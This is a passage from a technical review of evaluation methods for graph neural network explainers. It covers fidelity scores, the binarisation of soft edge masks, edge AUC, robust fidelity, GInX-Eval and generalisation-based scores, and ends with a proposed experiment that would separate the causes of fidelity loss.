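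But these factors don't measure how much fidelity is lost when a mask is made binary. The unfaithfulness formula takes the change that noise causes in the class score on each graph and subtracts one change from the other, so any constant difference between the two scores cancels out. If the class scores 5 on the full graph and 1 on the subgraph, and noise always lowers both scores by 0.5, unfaithfulness is 0 even though the network may predict another class on the subgraph (own example). Wang and colleagues describe ordinary fidelity as the special case without noise, but without noise their formula gives 0 for every explanation (own derivation).

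The comparison also doesn't control for explanation size. The full graph would score perfectly as its own explanation, and a soft mask keeps every edge at some weight. A soft mask may therefore do better simply because it is closer to the full graph.

The noise probably puts small subgraphs at a disadvantage. In a plain average over a node and ten neighbours, each counts for one-eleventh. If the cut leaves only one neighbour, that neighbour counts for half, so the same shift in its edge weight changes the result much more (own example). A GCN's scaling is more complicated but has a similar effect. This could be why the factor on Cora is so much larger for shifted weights than for deleted edges.

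Wang and colleagues also write that extracted subgraphs usually have no guarantee of preserving the output. Part of their argument is that GNNExplainer's objective maximizes the predicted class's probability, regardless of its original value. If the network gave a class 0.6, a mask that gives it 0.99 scores better than one that reproduces the 0.6. This difference arises before any edge is removed, so it counts toward the fidelity lost between the full graph and the soft-masked graph.

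### What edge AUC cannot detect

Suppose the six explanatory edges of a 25-edge graph each have a weight of 0.45, and the other 19 each have a weight of 0.40. Every explanatory edge ranks above all the others, so the edge AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 returns an empty graph. Adding 0.08 to every weight leaves the AUC at 1 and raises the weights to 0.53 and 0.48, so the same threshold now returns exactly the six explanatory edges.

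In a large graph, the top-ranked edges can be even worse when the AUC is slightly below 1. In Wang and colleagues' BA-Shapes experiment, the network uses about 739 edges per node on average. If six of them form the motif and 15 others outrank all six, the AUC is still 0.98, although the top six edges include no motif edge (own example).

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) found a milder version of this in GNNExplainer's masks. It compared edge AUC with the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), which is sensitive to wrong edges near the top of the ranking. It also measured recall, the share of the motif's edges that remain in the explanation, at cut-offs of 6 and 20.

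| Explained node | Edge AUC | PR AUC | Recall, cut-off 6 | Recall, cut-off 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Shoulder of house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom of house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Cycle | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Both motifs have six edges. If the cut-off is a number of edges, a six-edge explanation for a shoulder node contains only about three correct edges, despite an AUC of 0.98. A cut-off of 20 edges recovers most of the motif, but at least 14 of those edges are wrong (own arithmetic). Himmelhuber and colleagues object to setting the cut-off to the motif's size because this leaks part of the answer into the test.

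Another reason for caution is that Wang and colleagues found that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already had high AUCs on BA-Shapes early in the network's training, when its predictions were still poor. In the ZORRO experiments, plain gradients similarly had high precision on a barely trained network.

The AUC of the gradient baseline in the original GNNExplainer paper is doubtful. That comparison passed absolute gradients through a sigmoid, which preserves order and so should leave the AUC unchanged. But some gradients are as small as 0.00000001, and Wang and colleagues found that numerical error at that scale could move the AUC anywhere between 0.5 and 1. For example, the computer may round many sigmoid values to exactly 0.5, which creates ties (own explanation).

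### How often the predicted class changes

Himmelhuber and colleagues also counted label flips, where the network predicts a different class from the extracted subgraph than from the original input. On BA-Shapes, labels flipped for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations and 18% of PGExplainer's. GNNExplainer's rate was 66% for the top nodes of houses, with a cut-off of 6.

Top nodes are a fifth of all house nodes. If the 19% refers to house nodes and the same cut-off, predictions for the other house nodes flipped in only about 7% of cases (own arithmetic). The top nodes also had the highest recall in the table, so finding more of the planted motif didn't make the prediction less likely to flip.

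The network's uncertainty may explain the difference. On the full input, the entropy of its output averaged 1.31 for top nodes, 1.16 for bottom nodes and 0.93 for shoulder nodes. The maximum for four classes is 1.39 with natural logarithms. The network was therefore close to undecided about the top nodes, and a small change could flip the label (own interpretation). This means a flip rate depends on the network's confidence as well as the mask.

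Himmelhuber and colleagues also report a 39% flip rate for a third method, CF-GNNExplainer. That figure is hard to compare with the others because, as *MPGE* describes it, CF-GNNExplainer searches for deletions that change a node's prediction, so it isn't designed to produce a subgraph that preserves the prediction.

The flip rates compare the full input with the final subgraph and omit the soft-masked graph in between, so some of the 19% may be cases where the search had already failed to preserve the prediction before thresholding. The rates also miss losses that don't change the class, such as a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55.

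Himmelhuber and colleagues propose running the network on the final subgraph and, if the predicted label has changed, moving on to the next-best explanation. They also suggest choosing the subgraph's size by a search on test data. Neither step requires changing GNNExplainer's optimisation.

### Scores at different sparsity levels

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeeExplainer and compares it with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on ten datasets and two architectures, GIN and GCN. SeeExplainer divides the graph into small groups of connected nodes. It then deletes each group and each edge between groups, one at a time, and keeps those whose removal lowers the network's output by more than a threshold.

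They average their scores over five sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.9 and also report how far the score at a single level typically is from that average. The table gives both figures in percentage points, averaged for this report over the ten datasets.

| Explainer | Network | Mean fidelity score | Typical deviation between sparsity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | GIN | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| GNNExplainer | GCN | 7.6 | 5.6 |
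| PGExplainer | GIN | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| PGExplainer | GCN | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| SeeExplainer | GIN | 68.9 | 0.0 |
| SeeExplainer | GCN | 66.5 | 0.0 |

For the two soft-mask explainers, the deviation across sparsity levels is large relative to the average score. On DD, a dataset of large protein graphs, GNNExplainer averages 29.5 for the GIN, with a typical deviation of 17. Testing at a single sparsity level could therefore lead to quite a different conclusion than testing at another. The averages don't show which levels give higher scores.

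The low scores of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look like strong evidence against their subgraphs, but the metric combines two things. It is Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−, so the output on the full graph cancels (own derivation):

[p(full) − p(rest)] − [p(full) − p(sub)] = p(sub) − p(rest)

Here p(rest) is the output on what remains after removing the explanation. Suppose p(full) is 0.9. A subgraph with p(sub) = 0.9 and p(rest) = 0.5 scores 0.4, the same as one with p(sub) = 0.5 and p(rest) = 0.1, but only the first preserves the full graph's output exactly. Chen, Xia and colleagues also plot the two parts of the score separately as heat maps, and report that SeeExplainer has the lowest Fidelity− in most cases.

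SeeExplainer may score higher partly because its subgraphs are larger. It produces the same subgraph at every sparsity level, so its score stays constant, while the other methods have to meet each level. The paper doesn't report the sizes of SeeExplainer's subgraphs. An explanation that kept the entire graph would score p(full) minus the output on an empty graph, which can be high (own derivation). The comparison therefore doesn't show how GNNExplainer or PGExplainer would perform against SeeExplainer with subgraphs of equal size.

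There are two more reasons to be cautious about these results. The paper defines the output as that for the true label, but the networks for ENZYMES, a dataset of enzyme types, are only 34% to 40% accurate, so many of those scores must concern a class that the network didn't predict. Also, GNNExplainer's scores on the GCN are within 0.7 points of those of DeepLIFT, an attribution method that learns no mask, on all ten datasets, while on the GIN the two differ by as much as 82 points. The GCN results may reflect something in the set-up that the two methods share (own observation).

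### Differences between architectures

The architecture clearly matters, but studies differ on which architectures are easier to explain. Longa and colleagues found GCN easiest to explain and GIN hardest. In the SeeExplainer benchmark, GNNExplainer scores higher on GIN than on GCN for six of the ten datasets, and PGExplainer does so for seven (own count).

Longa and colleagues rank GINs as harder to explain than GCNs, although there is reason to expect binarisation to harm GCNs more. Deleting an edge is equivalent to giving it zero weight in a GIN's sum, but not in a GCN's scaling. Either other differences between the models outweigh this effect in their experiments, or their scoring doesn't capture it.

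Their scoring does differ a great deal from cutting raw edge weights. Before applying the 99 thresholds, they process each mask in three steps:

1. Give each node the average weight of its edges.
2. Discard the mask if its highest and lowest weights differ by less than 0.001.
3. Rescale the rest so that the lowest weight becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

The first step can change which edges survive. In the earlier example of a triangle A–B–C with a tail, the edge weights were 0.9 for AB, 0.8 for BC and 0.6 for CA. A threshold of 0.7 on the edges keeps AB and BC. After the conversion and rescaling, the node weights are 0.87 for A, 1 for B and 0.67 for C, so the same threshold keeps only nodes A and B, and therefore only the edge AB (own arithmetic).

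The third step prevents the empty graph in the AUC example. Applied directly to those edge weights, it would turn 0.45 into 1 and 0.40 into 0, so any threshold between 0 and 1 would give the right answer. The scores therefore come from a more forgiving procedure than cutting raw weights at 0.5. Averaging over all thresholds also hides whether fidelity declines gradually or collapses at one threshold.

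Longa and colleagues can't fully explain GIN's poor results, but they suspect that most explainers suit GCNs better because they were developed and tested on them. Their comparison includes only networks that learned the task, which excludes GraphSAGE and the graph attention network on three of the four graph-classification datasets, where they fell short of the required 95% training accuracy. The architecture rankings average over explainers and, for the overall result, over datasets. They don't measure how much a given mask loses when binarised.

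### Feeding an explanation back into the network

Explanations can change even when no threshold is applied to the mask. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues study networks with built-in explanations. They multiply the graph's edges by the learned weights, run the whole network again on this weighted graph, and compare the new explanation with the first.

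On BA-2motifs, the motif edges kept nearly the same scores in all four types of network tested. The scores of some background edges changed because these networks calculate an edge's score from the embeddings of its two end nodes. Lowering the weights of other edges changes the messages those nodes receive, so the score changes even if the edge and its features stay the same.

Tai, Liu and colleagues suggest that training gives some edges a stable signal, while the scores of others depend mainly on their surroundings. To test this, they varied the size penalty in one type of network. With a weak penalty, it was mainly the background edges whose scores changed with their surroundings. With a very strong one, the scores of the motif edges did too, and classification accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81%. Penalizing larger explanations can therefore make the scores of even the correct edges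 unreliable.

Self-Denoising uses this instability to improve the masks by lowering each edge's weight in proportion to how much its score changed on the second run. Edge AUC rose in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. The rate at which the predicted class changed when the network received the explanation showed no consistent trend. It fell from 1.80% to 1.13% for GSAT on Benzene. For a graph attention network on the larger mutagenicity dataset, it rose from 0.37% to 1.22%, so a better edge ranking can come with less faithful predictions.

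The initial flip rate of 0.37% is less impressive than it looks, because the average edge weight in those explanations was 0.89. Tai, Liu and colleagues point out that redundant edges make a low flip rate easy to reach. These results also come from soft masks, so they don't show what would happen if the masks were made binary.

The findings may apply differently to the two post-hoc explainers (own analysis). PGExplainer also scores edges from node embeddings, so feeding its weighted graph back into the frozen GNN should change PGExplainer's edge scores for the same reason. GNNExplainer does not score edges from node embeddings, so differences between its runs may instead come from the random starting values.

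In most networks with built-in explanations, the prediction for the full graph already comes from a soft-masked graph, so the drop from full to soft is zero by design, unlike in a frozen network. Networks with built-in explanations also learn to classify masked graphs during training, an advantage that the networks explained by GNNExplainer and PGExplainer may not have.

### The binarisation rule

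The rule used to make a mask binary can matter more than the mask itself. The table applies four rules to four invented masks for a 25-edge graph whose correct explanation has six edges. All four masks have an edge AUC of 1, and each entry shows how many edges the rule keeps (own arithmetic).

| Mask | Above 0.5 | Above the mean | Rescaled to 0–1, above 0.5 | Top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 at 0.45, 19 at 0.40 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
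| 6 at 0.90, 19 at 0.60 | 25 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 at 0.90, 3 at 0.30, 19 at 0.10 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 at 0.90, 10 at 0.45, 9 at 0.10 | 6 | 16 | 6 | 6 |

Top-k requires knowing the true size of the subgraph. With a fixed threshold, the edges kept depend on the overall level of the weights, which varies with the size penalty and with when the search stops. The mean and the rescaled threshold adapt to the overall level, but they fail when the weights form more than two groups.

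*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark of explainers, shows how much explanation size can vary under a single thresholding rule. With the mean as the threshold, GNNExplainer's explanations on Cora had a size of 107 to 109 for three architectures but 39 for GIN. ZORRO, which needs no threshold, had sizes from 33 to 45 on the same four architectures. Any comparison of fidelity between these architectures would therefore partly reflect differences in explanation size.

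A result by Tai, Liu and colleagues leads to a guarantee for some masks. They prove that changing the weights of a mask moves the average output over random binary subgraphs by no more than the total change in the weights. A binary mask is a special case, because drawing from it always gives the same subgraph. With F for the average output under the soft mask, as before, w(e) for an edge's soft weight and b(e) for its binary weight, it follows that (own derivation)

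|F − p(sub)| ≤ Σ |w(e) − b(e)|

Rounding the weights can change the output by at most the sum of the distances they move, so if all 25 weights are within 0.02 of 0 or 1, the change is at most 0.5. For the first mask in the table, the sum is 10.3, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. Even for the four sample weights from DGL's documentation, the sum is 0.78. A threshold of 0.5 gives the smallest possible sum because it moves every weight to the nearer of 0 and 1, but another rule may have a smaller actual loss. The limit also leaves out p(soft) − F, the error from running the network on the average graph.

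Because the sum runs over all edges, the guarantee gets weaker as graphs grow. *RISE* (2025) argues that the fidelity loss itself can also become large when molecules are represented in three dimensions. These representations have many more edges than a list of chemical bonds, so small inconsistencies between soft and binary weights can add up.

Wang and colleagues' study doesn't make even this limited comparison for PGExplainer, because it scored only PGExplainer's binary subgraphs, cut to the top 13.5% of edges on BA-Shapes. These edge-mask studies also don't compare the network's predictions on the same masks under several binarisation rules. Readers therefore can't tell from the published numbers how much fidelity is lost in searching for the mask and how much in making it binary. Anyone who already computes Fidelity− could separate the two losses with one additional run per graph, on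 the soft-masked graph.

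## Whether fidelity scores measure the explanation or the model's reaction to unfamiliar graphs

An extra run on the soft-masked graph would show at which step the prediction is lost, but not why. The network may fail to reproduce its original prediction on a subgraph because the search chose the wrong edges, because binarisation dropped the right ones, or because the network behaves oddly on any graph that small. On MUTAG, an NO₂ group has two bonds while the average molecule has about 31, and the training data contained no bare NO₂ groups.

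Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) illustrate this in *GInX-Eval* with a GIN trained on MUTAG. They projected the network's internal representations onto two dimensions and found that fragments explaining toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules. The GIN also classified these fragments as non-toxic. This misclassification worsens the explanation's Fidelity− score, whatever its cause. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) finds that evaluations still often neglect the problem.

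### Robust fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, start from a definition of a good explanation. With G for a random graph from the data, Ŷ for the network's output on it and Ψ for the explanation, they require that

I(Ŷ; G | G contains Ψ) ≤ ζ

average number of edges in Ψ ≤ s

where I is mutual information and ζ and s are small. The first condition means that once we know a graph contains the explanation, the rest of the graph tells us almost nothing more about the output. To check it for a house in BA-2motifs, one would collect the graphs that contain the house and see whether the network gives them all the same label. This involves only complete graphs. Fidelity− instead uses the output on the house alone, so it can disagree with the definition if the network handles complete graphs well and fragments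 badly. Fidelity+ has the same weakness, because a graph with its motif cut out is also unusual.

A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, so the absence of that edge is part of the evidence for the cycle class. A mask over existing edges can't show that absence (own observation).

Since nobody can compute the mutual information over all possible graphs, Zheng and colleagues propose two scores that keep the tested graphs close to the originals:

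Robust Fidelity+ = average of p(G) − p(G after deleting each explanation edge with probability α₁)

Robust Fidelity− = average of p(G) − p(explanation plus each other edge with probability α₂)

Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the standard scores. Setting them to 0 and 1 leaves every graph unchanged, so both scores are always 0. Zheng and colleagues use 0.1 and 0.9 and average over 50 draws. With these values, robust Fidelity− equals p(full) − F(w), where F is the multilinear extension and w gives explanation edges a weight of 1 and all others 0.9 (own derivation). The weights are only the probabilities of keeping each edge, so the network always runs on a binary graph.

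Suppose a network predicts "house" only if a graph contains a complete house and has at least 15 edges. The table compares two six-edge explanations for a 26-edge graph (own arithmetic).

| Explanation | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Six background edges | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

Fidelity− gives both explanations the same score because no six-edge graph meets the size condition. Robust Fidelity− separates them because nearly all the graphs used to compute it have enough edges. The example is a small version of one in the paper, where the network's task is to detect a long cycle in a large graph. Zheng and colleagues calculate that Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− is higher for a random explanation than for the cycle. By their definitions both should score 0 (own derivation), which would still be a failure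 because the cycle should score higher.

The house has a perfect robust Fidelity−, even though the network gives the house alone a probability of 0. Robust fidelity measures how much the edges matter when most of the graph is present, so a perfect score doesn't show that the explanation is sufficient by itself.

Robust Fidelity+ also depends on the size of the explanation. With α₁ = 0.1, a two-edge explanation keeps both edges in 81% of draws, so its score can't exceed 0.19, while a six-edge explanation can reach 0.47 (own arithmetic). Scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of similar size.

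The paper's theoretical guarantee for large graphs assumes that the network becomes less reliable as a graph differs by more edges from the nearest typical one. The proof shows that a lower bound on robust Fidelity+ minus robust Fidelity− rises with the quality of the explanation. This doesn't by itself show that the difference rises (own observation).

### How far the rankings changed

Zheng and colleagues give two real cases, each comparing the correct explanation with a misleading one that contains no information about the label.

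| Dataset | Explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | correct | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.169 | 0.002 |
| BA-2motifs | misleading | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| MUTAG | correct | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.092 | 0.303 |
| MUTAG | misleading | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.056 | 0.352 |

On both datasets, the misleading explanation does better than the correct one on both standard scores but worse on both robust scores. On BA-2motifs, the two explanations differ by less than 0.02 on the standard scores, so that ranking means little. On MUTAG, standard Fidelity− wrongly favors the misleading explanation by a wide margin. Even robust Fidelity−, which deletes only about a tenth of the edges outside the explanation, is above 0.3 for both MUTAG explanations. Either this network's output changes a lot after small deletions or the network relies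 on other parts of the molecule (own interpretation).

The main experiment altered the known explanations in four datasets by removing some correct edges and adding some wrong ones. It then tested whether each score ranked the altered explanations by edit distance, the number of edge changes needed to restore the correct explanation. Ideally, the rank correlation with edit distance would be −1 for Fidelity+ scores and 1 for Fidelity− scores.

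| Network | Dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN | BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
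| GIN | BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN | MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

Each standard score has the wrong sign in four of the eight rows, while each robust score has the wrong sign in only one. The near-perfect correlations are easier to achieve than they look. Zheng and colleagues held the share of added edges fixed, varied the share of removed edges over six levels, and averaged the resulting correlations, so a value of 1 means that six average scores were in the right order each time. The test doesn't show whether the scores penalise unnecessary edges, and Zheng and colleagues say that neither the standard nor the robust scores do. Partly for this reason, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* relies mainly on AUC.

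The choice of α also matters. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for robust Fidelity+ has the wrong sign when α₁ exceeds 0.2. Users who don't already know the correct explanation can't check their setting this way.

All the measures rank the explanations backwards for the GIN on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalises poorly there, but its test accuracy was 97%. The GIN may have learned to use something other than the grid, in which case edit distance from the grid is the wrong standard (own interpretation). The same doubt applies to their remark that edge AUC agrees perfectly with edit distance, because both compare an explanation with the same known answer.

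The experiment's candidates are randomly damaged copies of correct answers, so it doesn't test masks from GNNExplainer or PGExplainer. The errors in those masks may be systematic, and the masks have soft weights, which the experiment never uses.

### GInX-Eval: adapting the network before scoring

Robust fidelity changes the graphs as little as possible. Amara and colleagues instead delete many edges and let the network get used to the result, an approach that Hooker and colleagues developed for image classifiers in 2018. The procedure is:

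1. Rank the edges of every graph by the explainer's weights.
2. Delete the top fraction t of the edges from all training and test graphs.
3. Fine-tune the trained network on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
5. Repeat for values of t from 0.1 upwards in steps of 0.1.

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after deleting the top fraction t

A high score means that even the adapted network can't predict accurately without the deleted edges. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to accuracy losses at small t, so explainers that rank the most important edges first score higher.

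The validation of the method used synthetic graphs containing either houses or grids and compared three artificial edge rankings, with the motif edges first, last or in random order. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when background edges were deleted first. With fine-tuning, it no longer did, but deleting motif edges first still caused a sharp drop. This is fairly direct evidence that the model's reaction to unfamiliar graphs can lower fidelity scores. It isn't conclusive, because the original network may have used the background and then learned to do without it during fine-tuning (own observation).

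The paper also reports that random explanations ranked highest under standard fidelity on BA-2motifs, as did the reversed correct explanation on a set of digit images. But these artificial explanations kept their full masks, while the real explainers kept only their top ten edges. A random mask gives nearly every edge some weight, and a reversed mask keeps everything outside the motif, so both retain much more of the graph than the correct explanation does. Size alone might account for their high scores (own observation).

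For the two soft-mask explainers, the results differ:

- **GNNExplainer** did about as well as the random and correct rankings on GInX. It also had a high EdgeRank, and Amara and colleagues list it among the best choices.
- **PGExplainer** was no better than random according to one passage, but another says that it did well on GInX and had low EdgeRank scores except on the house-and-grid data.

Matching the correct ranking is weaker evidence for an explainer than it seems, because the random ranking also matched it on every dataset with a known answer except Benzene. Deleting 30% of a BA-2motifs graph's edges at random leaves all six edges of a house intact only 12% of the time (own arithmetic). At 30% removal, GInX can identify a bad explainer that avoids the motif, but it can hardly separate a good explainer from a random one.

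Amara and colleagues also compare deleting edges (hard removal) with giving them zero weight (soft removal). On MUTAG, after fine-tuning, removing 90% of the edges, starting with the motif, lowered accuracy by 10 points with zero weights and by 18 or 28 points with deletion (the paper gives both figures). Zero weights have less effect because the GIN, as the paper describes it, adds a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's feature vector instead of multiplying by it, so the neighbour's information still gets through when the mask is zero (own reading).

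The main objection to GInX-Eval, as to STORE, is that the adapted network is no longer the one the user wanted to explain. Suppose a network relies on one chemical group, and a second group always occurs with it. An explainer that correctly finds the first group would get a low GInX score, because fine-tuning lets the network switch to the second (own example). Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated edges can hide an accuracy drop until all of them are removed. If an explainer deletes differently shaped parts from the two classes, the fine-tuned network can also learn to recognise the shape of what is missing (own observation). Zheng and colleagues also object that evaluators often cannot retrain the network.

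GInX-Eval arguably tests something different, namely whether the highlighted edges contain information about the label that the rest of the graph lacks. Amara and colleagues propose it for checking explainers and known answers, not for routine scoring. *F-Fidelity* combines fine-tuning with a better-controlled test that damages explainers step by step so that the correct ranking is known. However, it reports those experiments for images, time series and language, not graphs.

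These remedies haven't ended the dispute. According to *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026), Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that faithfulness metrics aren't interchangeable, and in 2026 they constructed explanations that score well without explaining the model.

### Judging explanations by generalisation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use unfamiliar graphs as the test itself. They reason that if an explanation contains the true cause of a label, a network taught to focus on it should do better when other properties of the graphs change. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) works as follows:

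1. Train a network on one part of the data, such as the lightest quarter of the molecules, and run an explainer on it.
2. Keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph, and find the connected pattern that occurs most often among them.
3. Mark every occurrence of this pattern in the training graphs.
4. Train a new network with a penalty on its sensitivity to unmarked nodes.
5. Compare its accuracy on the other parts of the data with that of a network trained without the penalty.

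EGS = (guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) ÷ ordinary accuracy × 100%

The study covers 11,200 networks, four datasets, four architectures and eight explainers, including GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask. With the correct explanations and a graph attention network, all 32 scores in the main table are positive, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. Each score is the best of three results, one for each remaining part of the data, which inflates the size of the gains. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the best would still be positive seven times in eight, but all 32 would be positive only about 1% of the time (own arithmetic). The consistent sign is therefore some evidence of a real effect. With a GIN, even correct explanations reduced accuracy in two cases on the Fluoride-Carbonyl data.

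On MUTAG, most explainers improved generalisation, but much less than the correct explanations did. On graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly 0. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal trace this to step 2, which often returned a plain three-node path. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so step 3 marked every node and the penalty had no effect. PGExplainer was one of two explainers with gains on three of the four parts of the triangle data. They don't single out GNNExplainer when they discuss the results.

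PGExplainer's gain is weak evidence about its soft masks, because the method converts edge weights to nodes, binarises them and replaces the individual explanations with one pattern for the whole dataset. EGS, like edge AUC, would probably give a low score to an explainer that correctly identifies a misleading pattern the network relies on (own observation).

### An experiment that would separate the causes

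None of these methods compares a soft mask with the subgraph cut from it. The following design, proposed here, would do so while controlling for unfamiliar graphs:

1. Train several networks on ordinary graphs, several on the same graphs with random edge weights, and several on graphs with randomly deleted edges.
2. Run GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on each network and save the soft masks.
3. Binarise every mask by several rules, including a fixed threshold and top-k for a range of k.
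4. Record p(full), p(soft) and p(sub), computing p(sub) both with zero weights and with deleted edges.
5. Run the same network on random subgraphs with the same number of edges, nodes and connected pieces as each explanation.

With p(random) for the average over those random subgraphs, the total drop can be rewritten as

p(full) − p(sub) = [p(full) − p(random)] − [p(sub) − p(random)]

The second bracket measures how much the explanation adds over a random subgraph of the same size. For PGExplainer on BA-2motifs it is 0.52, calculated here from the Fidelity− figures in the survey by Yuan and colleagues. The first bracket mixes two effects, because a random subgraph is unfamiliar to the model and also lacks important edges. The differently trained networks help separate these effects.

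| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| p(soft) is low for all networks | The search didn't find a good mask |
| p(soft) is low, except for networks trained with edge weights | Unfamiliar fractional weights |
| p(soft) is high and p(sub) is low, but another rule at the same size restores the prediction | Binarisation |
| p(sub) is low even for the known motif, except for networks trained with deleted edges | Unfamiliar small graphs |

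The two rows that compare networks are indirect evidence, because differently trained networks may also use different edges. Using the original network's predictions as training targets, as suggested for STORE, would reduce this problem. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* warns that output scores are hard to compare across models, so one should measure the gap within each network.

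Researchers have already done several parts of this separately:

| Part | Existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same masks, soft and binary | Wang and colleagues; Funke and colleagues | The difference between p(soft) and p(sub) |
| Several binarisation rules | Funke and colleagues, for nodes and features | Edge masks |
| Random control | Yuan and colleagues; Amara and colleagues | p(soft) for the same masks |
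| Training on edge weights | STORE | p(soft) and p(sub) before and after |
| Training on deleted edges | GInX-Eval | New masks for the adapted network |

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) applies the random control by scoring the top 10% of edges on their advantage over randomly chosen ones, though it uses gradients rather than learned masks.

The missing measurements require little computation. With five binarisation rules and a hundred random subgraphs for each, one explained graph needs just over 500 runs of the network. At a thousand runs per second, the 1,000 graphs of BA-2motifs would take under nine minutes for each combination of explainer and network, plus the time to compute the masks (own arithmetic).
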